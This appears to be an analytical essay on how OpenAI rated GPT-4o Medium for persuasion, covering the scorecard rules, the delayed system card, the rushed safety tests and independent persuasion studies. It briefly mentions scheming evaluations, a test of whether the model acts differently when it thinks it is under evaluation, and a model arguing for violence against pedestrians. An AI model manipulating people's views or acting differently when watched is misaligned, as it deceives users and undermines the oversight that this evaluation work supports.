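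Any future test will have to account for people behaving differently when they talk. In *Voice-based debate with an AI adversary is associated with increased divergent ideation* (2026), spoken debates contained more messages and more words than written ones. A voice model might therefore persuade more only because the conversation is longer. *The sound of persuasion* avoids this problem for a narrower question, the effect of a speaker's apparent gender. In that experiment, 4,300 people had phone conversations with AI agents that all had the same prompt but were randomly given a male- or female-sounding voice. Researchers could test the red teamers' worry in a similar way, by presenting the same false claim to people in print, in a flat voice or in an emotional voice.

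## How did persuasion set the model's overall rating, and what did that change?

OpenAI explained in the system card that a model's overall risk is its highest risk in any category. GPT-4o's Medium for persuasion therefore made the whole model Medium, although its other three ratings were Low. The overall rating depended on a single text experiment. If GPT-4o's articles and chatbots had done slightly worse against the professional writers, OpenAI would have rated the model Low.

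### Where the rule comes from

OpenAI attributed the rule to the Preparedness Framework, but the Beta version doesn't state it. The closest passage says that OpenAI's commitments take effect "when any of the tracked risk categories increase in severity", even if the others don't change. OpenAI reasoned that a model's abilities in different fields don't necessarily improve at the same rate, and it wanted to "err on the side of safety". The document sometimes refers to a model's "score" or "overall" risk as if there were only one, but it never explains how to combine the categories, and its mock scorecard has no row for a total.

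Taking the highest score is still the natural way to fill the gap. OpenAI could release a model only if no category was above Medium after safeguards, which is the same as requiring the highest score to be Medium or lower. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a summary of the Beta framework, also describes a model's score as its highest level in any category. The system card probably just stated what OpenAI had meant from the start.

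### What the highest score hides

Averaging the category ratings instead of taking the highest would be dangerous because it could hide a severe risk in one category. If the levels are numbered from 1 for Low to 4 for Critical, a model rated Critical for biological weapons and Low in the other three categories averages 1.75, which is below Medium. Averaging also makes sense only if the steps between levels are equally large and a step in persuasion is worth the same as a step in cybersecurity. Taking the highest rating requires only that each level have the same consequences in every category, which is true under OpenAI's rules.

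Setting the overall rating by the highest category rating makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a model is Low in all four categories, and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrongly rated Medium. The chance that the overall rating is wrongly raised to Medium is then about 19%. That is tolerable at Medium, where a mistake has few consequences, but a similar mistake at High would hold up a release.

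The highest score also depends on which risks OpenAI tests, because a risk it doesn't rate can't raise the overall rating. Within the CBRN category, the system card rates GPT-4o only for biological threats. The mock scorecard also has a fifth row that GPT-4o's scorecard lacks, for "unknown unknowns", meaning catastrophic risks that OpenAI hasn't yet identified.

OpenAI's single overall rating leaves out most of the detail in the four category scores. If every category is either Low or Medium, 15 of the 16 possible combinations make the model Medium overall. A model that helps experts make known weapons, doubles the speed of hackers and carries out long tasks by itself would get the same overall rating as GPT-4o, which was rated Low in all three of those categories. The Safety Advisory Group recommended a "borderline medium" for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the qualifier and classified the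 overall risk as Medium.

Readers also can't tell from the three Low ratings how close GPT-4o came to the next level, but its test results suggest it wasn't close in cybersecurity or model autonomy. With ten attempts at each hacking challenge, it solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It also failed all 100 trials of the tasks that tested whether it could replicate itself from start to finish.

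GPT-4o's Low rating for biology is less clear. The model scored 69% on questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, and Zach Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI's chart showed that the model clearly helped people with the biological tasks. GPT-4o may have been nearly as close to a Medium rating in biology as it was to a Low rating in persuasion.

### What Medium changed in practice

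GPT-4o's Medium rating was the highest at which OpenAI could release a model, but extra requirements began only at High.

| | GPT-4o, at Medium | A model that scores High before safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Allowed | Blocked until safeguards bring the score down to Medium |
| Security against theft | No additional duty | Stricter controls, which might include limiting access to a list of named people |
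| Further development | Allowed | Allowed |

In the framework's worked example, a High persuasion score leads to both a blocked release and stricter security. GPT-4o's Medium score required neither. This is why the later dispute over whether GPT-4o should have been rated High matters much more than whether its text should have been rated Low.

The example also includes an outside audit of the persuasion score. OpenAI did not report any outside check of GPT-4o's persuasion score, though persuasion was the one category that determined the overall rating. The two outside laboratories it brought in tested other capabilities: METR tested the model's ability to work autonomously, and Apollo Research tested its capacity for scheming against its overseers.

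The move from Low to Medium had at most a procedural effect, since changes to the scorecard went through the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership. The company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the Beta version, dropped the Low and Medium levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its preparedness work.

OpenAI itself sometimes made Medium sound more consequential than it was. In a May 2024 safety update, it promised not to release a model that crossed a "Medium" risk threshold until safeguards had brought its score "back to 'Medium'". According to the system card, GPT-4o crossed the Medium threshold from below, so the promise, taken literally, would have required OpenAI to hold it back until its score was Medium, which it already was. OpenAI presumably meant a model that crosses from Medium into High, which is where both the framework and the system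 card set the limit.

*OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* makes a different mistake, reporting that OpenAI would not release a model rated Medium after safeguards. Under that rule, GPT-4o's persuasion score could have stopped its release. Fortune (2025) later correctly reported that OpenAI's old limit ruled out releasing only models rated above Medium.

### The missing score after safeguards

The Safety Advisory Group's borderline Medium was a pre-mitigation score. The release rule depends on the post-mitigation score, and the system card doesn't give one for persuasion. The scorecard entry is "Medium", with no label showing whether it applies before or after safeguards. In the web version, OpenAI printed the rule about post-mitigation scores beside the scorecard, so a reader could easily take the Medium for a post-mitigation score.

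The omission doesn't affect whether OpenAI was allowed to release GPT-4o. Safeguards are supposed to lower a score, so a model rated Medium without them should be Medium or Low with them, and OpenAI could release it at either rating. But the omission leaves readers unsure which rating the released model deserved.

If safeguards had lowered GPT-4o's persuasion score from Medium to Low, as they do in the mock scorecard, the released model would have been Low in all four categories and therefore Low overall. That probably didn't happen. The system card's table of safeguards covers six risks, such as imitating a user's voice and generating copyrighted music, but not persuasion. OpenAI's usage policies forbid intentionally deceiving or misleading people, and the company monitors for violations. This may stop some propagandists, but it doesn't make the model's essays less convincing.

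For other risks, OpenAI published figures from before and after its safety work. When GPT-4o should have refused to identify a speaker from a recording, an early version refused 83% of the time and the released version 98%. Persuasion effect sizes for both versions would have shown whether the persuasion score fell.

### How journalists and other readers understood the rating

The Verge reported the result accurately in August 2024. Its article, quoted at length in beSpacific's *OpenAI says its latest GPT-4o model is ‘medium’ risk*, explained that the overall rating was the highest of the four category ratings and that only persuasion was above Low. It also said that GPT-4o was not more persuasive than human writers overall. Its one questionable detail is the term "writing samples" for the successful material, since some of the three wins may have been chatbot conversations. The news agency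 IANS was more specific about the source of the risk, and DT Next's headline, *Latest AI model poses ‘medium risk’ for political persuasion via text*, included both the topic and the format.

OpenAI rated GPT-4o's audio Low for persuasion and did not attribute any safeguard to the persuasion score. But McKay wrote in *OpenAI Publishes GPT-4o Model Card Detailing Extensive Safety and Risk Mitigation Measures* that the model's potential for persuasion was a borderline Medium risk, "particularly in audio", and that this led to additional safety measures before release.

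The summary under the headline of *OpenAI says its latest GPT-4o model comes with ‘medium’ risk* (Paul, 2024) was about users becoming emotionally attached to the model's humanlike voice. OpenAI discussed that concern in the system card but did not score it, so it did not affect the rating. Most of the system card is about the voice, which may be why readers looked to the voice to explain the Medium rating.

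ConductAtlas, a website that analyses company documents, wrongly attributed the Medium rating to CBRN and cybersecurity, two categories in which OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Low. It acknowledged that it had worked from a truncated text. The mistake is easy to make because an overall rating of Medium doesn't show which of the four categories it came from. It matters because a Medium for weapons risks would be much more alarming than one for persuasion.

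Within weeks, some news coverage overlooked GPT-4o's Medium rating. The Verge Today's *OpenAI rates its new model “medium” risk*, a repost of a September 2024 Verge item, described o1, OpenAI's next major model, as the first that the company had rated Medium.

### Does a Medium rating matter?

Stein-Perlman made a more basic objection when OpenAI published the system card. He called the High thresholds "alarmingly high" and wrote that the Medium thresholds "don't matter at all". He was right about the Medium thresholds under the framework's rules, and OpenAI later gave much the same reason for abolishing the Low and Medium levels.

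*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that a Medium rating should have more serious consequences. It objects that OpenAI encourages the release of models with Medium capabilities for severe harm, and cites o1, which also scored Medium for persuasion. The objection is stronger for weapons than for persuasion, because OpenAI would have to block many useful writing tools if it withheld every model rated Medium for persuasion.

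The best defence of the Medium level is its stated purpose of giving early warning, which a scale starting at High couldn't do. Some measures that OpenAI would need at High, such as stronger security, take a long time to put in place. OpenAI therefore planned to forecast how risks would develop and to keep an internal "preparedness roadmap", so that the measures would be ready in time. An early review, *OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework: Praise & Recommendations*, praised the four levels partly because they gave outsiders some idea of how OpenAI expected the risks to grow.

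In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* (2025), Mowshowitz defended the lower levels after OpenAI removed them. He accepted that they could be called non-functional, since every decent model would by then be at least Medium. But he thought they had helped people compare models on a common scale and ask how dangerous Medium was. In his view, a company has to track risks long before they become problems, and he was particularly unhappy that OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion.

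This answers Stein-Perlman only in part, because a warning is useful only if someone acts on it. OpenAI did not report that GPT-4o's score had led it to prepare for a model rated High for persuasion, and the system card doesn't forecast when one might arrive. The Medium level is also so broad that OpenAI would learn very little if the next model received the same rating. Effect sizes like those it published for GPT-4o's voice would give better warning if OpenAI used the same test each time.

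## Why did the system card come three months after the launch?

OpenAI published the system card 87 days after it released GPT-4o, most likely because it wanted one report on the whole model and the voice feature wasn't ready until the end of July. But people had been using the text model since May, and GPT-4o's Medium rating came from its text. OpenAI seems to have settled that rating before the launch, after a week of hurried tests.

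### What came out when

OpenAI wrote in its launch post on 13 May that GPT-4o "does not score above Medium risk in any of these categories". It didn't give separate ratings for the four tracked categories, so nobody outside the company could tell which risk was highest, or whether GPT-4o had reached Medium in any of them. OpenAI also wrote that it had tested the model with and without safeguards, using custom fine-tuning and prompts to bring out its abilities. It left further details to a "forthcoming system card" but gave no release date.

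OpenAI released only part of the model that day. GPT-4o could take text and images and reply in text, and the company began offering it to both free and paying ChatGPT users. It planned to add the new voice mode "in the coming weeks", first as an early test for subscribers, but this took eleven weeks. On 30 July, OpenAI opened voice to a small group of subscribers and planned a wider release for the fall, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Debuts Advanced Voice AI for Subscribers*. In its announcement, which iClarified reproduced, the company promised to publish a detailed report in early August on GPT-4o's capabilities, limitations and safety tests. It published the system card nine days after the voice release.

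| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early March | Outside red teamers start testing early versions of GPT-4o |
| 8 May | Date on the risk scorecard that OpenAI later added to its launch post |
| 13 May | OpenAI releases GPT-4o for text and images |
| After 13 May | METR and Apollo Research test the released text model |
| Late June | The red teaming described in the system card ends |
| 12 July | The Washington Post reports on rushed safety tests |
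| 22 July | Five US senators write to OpenAI |
| 24 to 26 July | OpenAI adds an overall Medium rating to the launch post |
| 30 July | A small group of subscribers gets the voice mode |
| 8 August | OpenAI publishes the system card |

In July, OpenAI added a short "Risk Scorecard" section to the launch post, which rated the overall risk Medium both before and after safeguards but still gave no ratings by category. The post now has the full table, which rates persuasion Medium both before and after safeguards and everything else Low. The table fills a gap in the system card by showing that OpenAI did not think its safeguards had lowered GPT-4o's persuasion rating.

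The scorecard is dated 8 May, five days before the launch. The date may originally have applied only to the overall rating, since the category ratings appeared on the page later. But OpenAI could hardly have worked out an overall rating without rating the categories first. If the date is right, the company could have published all four ratings in a single line on launch day.

### A week of tests

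OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had run its Preparedness tests throughout the model's development, "including a final sweep before model launch". The Washington Post had already reported on what was probably that sweep. Three people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests and meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began, and the testers finished them in one week despite complaints from employees.

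A member of the Preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, confirmed that the tests took place in a single week and called the timing "squeezed", but he thought a week was enough to complete them. In April he had agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested if the new tests turned up anything alarming. The team began rehearsing a few weeks before the launch and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have limited time to analyse the results.

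OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, told the newspaper that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024) gave a harsher account that October in Fortune's *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model*. One source told them that the teams had nine days to complete their safety assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day. Safety staff pleaded with Murati for more time, which she had sometimes given before other launches, but she told them the date couldn't move. OpenAI wanted to launch the day before Google's developer conference on 14 May, where Google was due to present new AI features. According to Fortune, the safety team had not finished or verified all its tests by the launch, though its preliminary view was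 that GPT-4o was safe to release. OpenAI denied this characterisation and said that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates.

A week and nine days are compatible if the nine days covered all the safety work and the week covered only the Preparedness tests. The 8 May scorecard is harder to reconcile with tests that were still unfinished on 13 May. If the testing began nine days before the launch, on 4 May, the scorecard dates from the middle of it and was perhaps provisional. Both articles rely on anonymous sources. The best evidence for the short schedule is the account of the Preparedness team member, who was defending the tests and so had reason to play the problem down.

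Any harm from the rush depends on the test. A computer can run and grade hacking challenges overnight, but a persuasion study needs human participants. An online survey can reach thousands of them in a few days, so a one-week study is feasible. But that schedule leaves no time to survey participants again a week later, as OpenAI did in its voice study, and little time to rerun the comparisons that GPT-4o won.

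OpenAI did not publish the dates of the text study, so it may have done some of the work earlier, on a previous version of the model. That would have given it more time, but the rating would then be based partly on a version the public never used.

### What OpenAI had promised to publish

In the Beta framework, OpenAI promised to "maintain a dynamic (i.e., frequently updated) Scorecard" with the risk level in each category. It did not explicitly promise to publish the scorecard. The framework's only explicit rule on who would see OpenAI's reports and decisions concerned the board and OpenAI staff.

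However, the scorecard was supposed to be one of the three sections of the framework, which OpenAI had published. The company wrote that it would "indicate our current assessments" of each risk there, and the details of its tests belonged there too. The natural reading is that anyone who opened the document would find both. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written when the document came out, noted that the company hadn't yet launched the scorecard. OpenAI still hadn't published one when it released GPT-4o five months later, though it had never set a deadline for doing so.

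OpenAI and six other companies had also made voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the White House document recording them, says the companies agreed to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to include safety evaluations, with any results on dangerous capabilities that a company could responsibly disclose, and the results of adversarial testing of the model's "fitness for deployment". The GPT-4o system card fits this description quite well, but again there is no deadline. The closest the document comes is in its introduction, which lists publishing test results as part of a company's duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public". This is probably a loose statement of aims, though a strict reader could take it to require publication before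 release.

It is also debatable whether GPT-4o was within scope. The commitments apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", a focus that Ee and O'Brien found notable in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*. If the frontier means the best models of July 2023, such as the original GPT-4, then GPT-4o probably qualified. If the frontier moves with each new release, the answer is less clear, because OpenAI described GPT-4o as only matching GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, though it was better with images and sound. OpenAI evidently thought the commitments applied, because it cited them in both the launch post and the system card. In a later update on the same commitments, OpenAI (2025) also said it evaluated each risk with its "dynamic Scorecard".

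Altman had been similarly vague about timing. In Senate testimony in May 2023, he called for "internal and external testing prior to release and publication of evaluation results". "Prior to release" applies to the testing, but it is unclear whether it also applies to the publication.

### Was OpenAI waiting for the voice?

OpenAI did not explain the delay in the system card, but its launch post strongly suggests that it had always planned a single report. In the post, OpenAI promised that the card would address "the full range" of what GPT-4o could take in and produce, and a complete account of the voice wasn't possible in May. The red teamers worked in four phases, and in the last one 65 of them used the voice mode in the iPhone app, as a customer would. OpenAI reported more than 70 outside testers at the launch and more than 100 in the card. The voice persuasion study also can't have fitted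 into the week of tests before the launch, since its follow-up alone took a week.

The card was nearly on time for the voice feature, coming nine days after the first subscribers got it and before the wider release. Held also told the Post that OpenAI had withheld some multimedia features "initially to continue our safety work", as a careful company should.

This is a weaker excuse for delaying the text results. Most of the Preparedness tests covered only text and images, and persuasion was the only category that OpenAI also tested on audio. The three Low ratings and the Medium for text didn't depend on the voice. OpenAI also didn't wait for all its testing to finish, since red teaming of GPT-4o's API, the version for software developers, was still going on when the card came out. OpenAI could have published a card on text in May and added the voice in August. It had done much the same with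 GPT-4, which had one card for the model and another for its vision features.

OpenAI has a better defence, though it doesn't work for persuasion. In a footnote to the system card, it wrote that it had found no additional risks from text and vision beyond those in the two GPT-4 cards. On this view, users of the text model already had most of the relevant information. That may be fair for problems such as harmful instructions, but OpenAI published both of the older cards before it had the Preparedness Framework, so neither could contain a persuasion rating under it.

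The delay probably made little difference to ordinary users, few of whom would have stopped using ChatGPT on learning that its essays were roughly as persuasive as an op-ed. It mattered more to researchers and legislators, who for three months had to take OpenAI's word that GPT-4o was below High on every risk. They had good reason to want the evidence, especially because an internal test after the launch reportedly pointed to a higher persuasion rating.

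The rushed launch may also explain part of the delay. A team that finished its tests only days before the launch, or hadn't quite finished them, would have had no time to write a detailed report. But that accounts for a few weeks at most, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI left out the four category ratings.

### Questions from Congress

Political pressure may also explain the timing. On 22 July, Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues wrote to Altman, citing the Post's article among others. They asked whether OpenAI let independent experts test its systems before release, and requested documentation of how it planned to meet its White House commitments, all by 13 August (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company was dedicated to "rigorous safety protocols at every stage of our process", as NDTV reported.

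OpenAI published the system card five days before the senators' deadline, but it had announced the card in May, and the voice release is a simpler explanation for the August date. The senators may have had more influence on the scorecard in the launch post. The scorecard appeared within four days of their letter, after ten weeks in which OpenAI had given no overall rating, though the timing could be a coincidence.

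On the day the card came out, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent Altman another letter, asking whether OpenAI had changed its safety reviews after an employee warned that it had rushed GPT-4o through "a compressed safety timeline" (Warren and Trahan, 2024). The card didn't help answer this because it mentioned the final sweep without giving its length.

### Later system cards

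OpenAI published its next major system card on 12 September 2024, the same day it released o1-preview. It has usually published cards on launch day since then. One exception was deep research, a tool that writes reports from online sources, which reached its first users about three weeks before its card came out in February 2025.

When OpenAI announced Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 (*Our updated Preparedness Framework*), it promised clearer guidance on how it evaluates models and discloses the results. The day before, it had released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying the model wasn't a frontier model.

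## Was GPT-4o more persuasive than its rating said?

Sometime after the launch, a safety researcher at OpenAI found that GPT-4o seemed to exceed the company's threshold for persuasion and told colleagues that the model might be High. Kahn and colleagues reported this in October 2024. OpenAI disputed their account, but its reply confirms that the higher ratings existed. The company blamed them on a methodological flaw in the tests and maintained that GPT-4o was safe to release at Medium.

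In independent experiments since then, GPT-4o has performed well above the bottom of Medium. Whether it came near High depends on which of OpenAI's two descriptions of High you use.

### The score OpenAI rejected

The Wall Street Journal had published parts of the story a week earlier. Axios' *OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit* (2024) summarised the newspaper's report that OpenAI had released GPT-4o despite concerns that it was undertested and too risky to deploy. Fortune confirmed parts of the timeline with several people, but it attributed the High result to a single anonymous source, apparently the same one who described the nine days of testing before the launch.

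GPT-4o was already rated Medium, so the threshold in question must be the one between Medium and High. A High score would have barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-4o without further safeguards, but the public was already using the model when the researcher reported the finding. If OpenAI had accepted that score, it would have had to develop a safeguard aimed at persuasion, since the system card lists none, or else restrict or withdraw the model.

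OpenAI has not identified the test, explained its flaw or published GPT-4o's corrected score. Fortune didn't say when the flaw was discovered. If it was before 8 August, OpenAI knew about the higher score when it published the system card and left it out.

It is quite plausible that OpenAI's later test was flawed. Weak human material makes any model look better, and a poor judge can do the same. Some persuasion tests use an AI model instead of people to decide which argument is more convincing, and Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) note in *It's the Thought that Counts* that attempts to match such verdicts to human ones have had limited success. There is no evidence that OpenAI's later test used an AI judge, but one could easily produce a misleading score. The result was also surprising, because GPT-4o's text had failed to beat professional writers overall before the launch. A model like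 that shouldn't turn out to be a "country-wide change agent" a few months later, so OpenAI was right to check.

Its reply is still unsatisfying, because finding a flaw in a test doesn't establish the right score. That requires fixing the test and running it again. A pre-registered threshold doesn't stop testers from throwing out the whole test. If a company looks for flaws only when a score is inconveniently high, its ratings will tend to be too low. OpenAI ran its final pre-launch tests in about a week, and it is unclear whether it examined them as critically as the later ones.

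OpenAI also said it was confident in the rating because hundreds of millions of people had used GPT-4o safely since May. This is poor evidence about persuasion, though it is good evidence against some other dangers. People rarely notice, let alone report, that their opinions have moved by a few points, and a model at the High level would do visible damage only if somebody used it for a large campaign, so months of uneventful use are about as likely at High as at Medium.

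### What independent researchers measured

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports the largest independent test of GPT-4o's persuasiveness, which the UK AI Security Institute and several universities ran between December 2024 and May 2025. The test involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a 100-point scale, discussed it in writing with a model for about nine minutes on average, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers had told the model which position to argue for. They compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

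In the study, the version of GPT-4o dated 6 August 2024, two days before the system card came out, moved opinions by 8.62 points. The version dated 27 March 2025 moved them by 11.76 points, more than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which were probably much larger models. In a direct comparison, the newer GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one.

The researchers attributed this gain to post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. They estimated that a model trained with 100 times the computing power of the best models then available would gain only 3.19 points, less than GPT-4o gained from the update. The update also reduced the share of GPT-4o's claims that were accurate by about 12.5 percentage points.

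Neither version is the one OpenAI launched in May 2024, so these figures don't directly test the original rating. But they show that the rating soon became outdated, because the name "GPT-4o" later covered models that differed considerably in how well they persuade.

GPT-4o was also persuasive without a conversation. Its conversations were 41% more persuasive than its 200-word message, a difference of 2.94 points, which implies that the message alone moved readers by about 7 points. But the experiment had no human persuaders, so it can't show on its own whether 7 or 8 points is a lot.

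### How much better prompts and training add

OpenAI didn't publish the prompts behind GPT-4o's persuasion scores, but *The Levers of Political Persuasion* gives some idea of how much the prompt matters. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight prompts. The simplest told the model to be as persuasive as it could, and each of the others recommended a particular strategy, such as telling stories or appealing to the listener's moral values.

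Prompting the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence worked best. Across all models, this prompt produced an effect of 10.60 points, 27% more than the 8.34 points from the simple prompt. Models did worse than with the simple prompt when they reframed the issue in moral terms or used "deep canvassing", which means drawing out the other person's views at length before arguing. A tester who chose a prompt because it sounded psychologically sophisticated could easily have underestimated how persuasive the model was.

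With the fact-heavy prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. The share of accurate claims dropped from 78% to 62%, probably because a model that has to produce so many facts runs out of good ones. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to invent information, it made more false claims but didn't become significantly more persuasive.

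Tailoring the argument to each participant added only 0.43 points on average, even when the model was given their age, politics and reasons for their view. In his review of the Beta framework, Zvi Mowshowitz had worried that tests of generic text would miss the advantage of tailoring, but this result suggests that the advantage is small.

The researchers also tried to train for persuasion specifically. They used 56,283 conversations to teach a copy of GPT-4o to predict how far a given reply would shift the other person's opinion. A chatbot then drafted 12 or 20 replies at each turn, and the trained copy picked the most promising. This "reward model" helped weaker systems most:

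| System | Change in persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Open-source Llama models, with reward model | +2.32 points |
| Leading commercial models including GPT-4o, with reward model | +0.63 points |
| Open-source Llama models, trained to imitate the most persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) |

The smallest Llama model in this part of the experiment rose from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers think a better reward model could produce a larger gain, since theirs chose only among replies to the same prompt.

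Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used a different technique, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success. This training made a very small model about as persuasive as much larger ones. But the listeners were also AI models, so the experiment is weak evidence about persuading people.

If OpenAI used a simple prompt for GPT-4o's text test, a fact-heavy one might have raised the persuasive effect by about a quarter. That would be enough to turn a marginal Medium into a secure one, but not to make a model as persuasive as an average columnist capable of changing opinion across a country. Better elicitation could therefore explain why a later internal test gave a higher score, but it could explain a High rating only if OpenAI's actual cut-off was much lower than the written definition suggests.

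### Comparing GPT-4o with people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured how persuasive ordinary people and four groups of more skilled persuaders are in conversation. The persuasiveness of ordinary people is one of OpenAI's comparisons for Medium. Kobi Hackenburg led this study and co-led *The Levers of Political Persuasion*. The designs are similar enough for a rough comparison because both studies recruited UK adults through the same survey company, used a 100-point scale and limited the conversations to ten turns.

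| Persuader | Effect in points | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 | *AI out-persuades expert humans* |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | *AI out-persuades expert humans* |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | *AI out-persuades expert humans* |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | *AI out-persuades expert humans* |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 8.6 | *The Levers of Political Persuasion* |
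| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | *AI out-persuades expert humans* |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 11.8 | *The Levers of Political Persuasion* |
| Six AI models pooled, including a version of GPT-4o | about 12.9 | *AI out-persuades expert humans* |

By this comparison, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was nearly twice as persuasive as an ordinary person and about as persuasive as a champion debater. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

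Differences of a point or two between the two experiments mean little. The first covered hundreds of issues and the second only ten, which the debaters had picked because they expected to argue them well. The GPT-4o figures average over all eight prompts, including the bad ones, while the six pooled models all used the fact-heavy prompt. The control groups also differed, as the second experiment gave its control group a neutral chat with GPT-4o. The gap between GPT-4o and ordinary people is too large for these differences to explain easily, but GPT-4o's tie with the debaters could have been a modest win or loss if the experiments had matched.

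The pooled figure directly compares AI with people, but it is weaker evidence about GPT-4o because several of the other five models are much newer.

The AI models owed their lead largely to speed. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the models write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, they lost their advantage over the coached debaters. For both humans and AI, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted very well how persuasive it was.

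This fits poorly with OpenAI's levels, which depend only on the quality of the material, because in conversation quantity makes the material itself more persuasive. A model whose individual arguments are no better than a person's can still be more persuasive by making three times as many.

### The Reddit experiment

The people in these surveys are paid and know they are in a study. Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were being studied. The researchers used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. OpenAI used the same forum in its tests of other models.

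According to *Can AI Change Your View?*, researchers posted AI-written comments under 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025. In one of three groups, the comments came only from GPT-4o, which the researchers had fine-tuned on earlier comments that won a delta. These comments won a delta 9% of the time, compared with 2.7% for human comments. That put GPT-4o ahead of 89% of regular commenters and 75% of the forum's experts, who had each earned at least 30 deltas.

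The other two groups scored higher, at 17% and 18%, but they mixed GPT-4o with models from Anthropic and Meta, so their results can't be attributed to GPT-4o alone. Those two groups differed only in that the models in one also received personal details about the person they were answering. This barely changed the result, just as in the survey experiments. Imitating successful arguments doesn't seem to be a very good way to bring out persuasive ability either, since the fine-tuned GPT-4o had the lowest score of the three groups.

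The comparison with human commenters favors the AI. Many Reddit users write a comment in seconds, whereas the researchers generated 16 drafts for each post and had another model choose the best in a knockout tournament. They also had to discard more than half of the posts, which were later deleted, leaving 478. A delta can mark a small concession as well as a real change of mind. The experiment is good evidence that a fine-tuned GPT-4o could be more persuasive than typical human commenters in a real setting, but the threefold advantage is probably an overestimate.

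The forum's users hadn't agreed to take part, although the university's ethics committee had approved the study, a researcher read every comment before it was posted, and the team planned to tell the community afterwards. To personalise the comments, the researchers had an AI model guess people's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. Kowal and colleagues cite the study as one that raised severe ethical concerns. Only an extended abstract has been published, which makes the results harder to check.

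### Medium or High?

The evidence rules out a Low rating for GPT-4o's text, because a model that persuades people about twice as well as a stranger does must be more persuasive than a poor article. It also suggests that "borderline" was too low, at least for the August 2024 version in conversation. The case is less clear for written articles, because none of these experiments compared GPT-4o's articles with op-eds, and OpenAI's own study found no overall advantage over professional writers.

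The rating was right if High is read literally. High requires a "country-wide change agent", which has to reach a country, and the experiments reached only people who had signed up for paid surveys. If one voter in a hundred talked to the August version of GPT-4o, the electorate's average opinion would move by less than a tenth of a point. Most of that effect would also fade. In the follow-up to *AI out-persuades expert humans*, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, though the human persuaders' effect had almost disappeared.

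OpenAI later described a High threshold that is much easier to reach. In the system card for o1, its next major model, OpenAI said o1 didn't reach High because it didn't outperform top human writers. If beating the best human persuaders is enough, GPT-4o was close. The August 2024 version was about level with the champion debaters, and the March 2025 version was ahead of them by more than 3 points. Debaters typing in a chat window aren't quite "top human writers", and they would surely do better with time to polish an essay. But this reading makes the researcher's warning look much less strange. Someone who compared GPT-4o with skilled people, used a good prompt and let it hold a conversation could have got a score near or above the High threshold without making a mistake.

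This doesn't show that the researcher was right. The internal test was run before October 2024, so the stronger March 2025 version has no bearing on it, and the version available at the time only tied. The outside evidence makes a High score for the 2024 model possible under the looser description but very unlikely under the original one. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the test.

### Willingness to persuade

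All these experiments measure how well a model persuades when it tries. Kowal and colleagues measured whether models try at all when the cause is harmful. They told models to persuade a simulated user of one of 600 statements, which ranged from harmless facts to conspiracy theories and incitement to violence. Another model judged whether each message was an attempt to persuade, whether or not it succeeded.

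Many models often attempted persuasion on harmful topics. GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, argued that randomly hitting pedestrians with a wrench might be a useful "wake-up call" for society. This reply shows that safety training can fail even when a request is plainly abhorrent. But few people would find the argument convincing, and one reply from GPT-4o mini doesn't show how often the full GPT-4o would comply.

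*Cui bono ChatGPT 4o shows non deceptive strategic persuasion*, a small test of ChatGPT-4o, asked for the model's opinion on 20 decisions about AI safety. In the high-risk scenarios, the model attempted strategic persuasion at least once under each of four conditions. The author had expected more attempts when the model seemed to be in real use than when it seemed to be under evaluation, but concluded that its persuasion was not deceptive.

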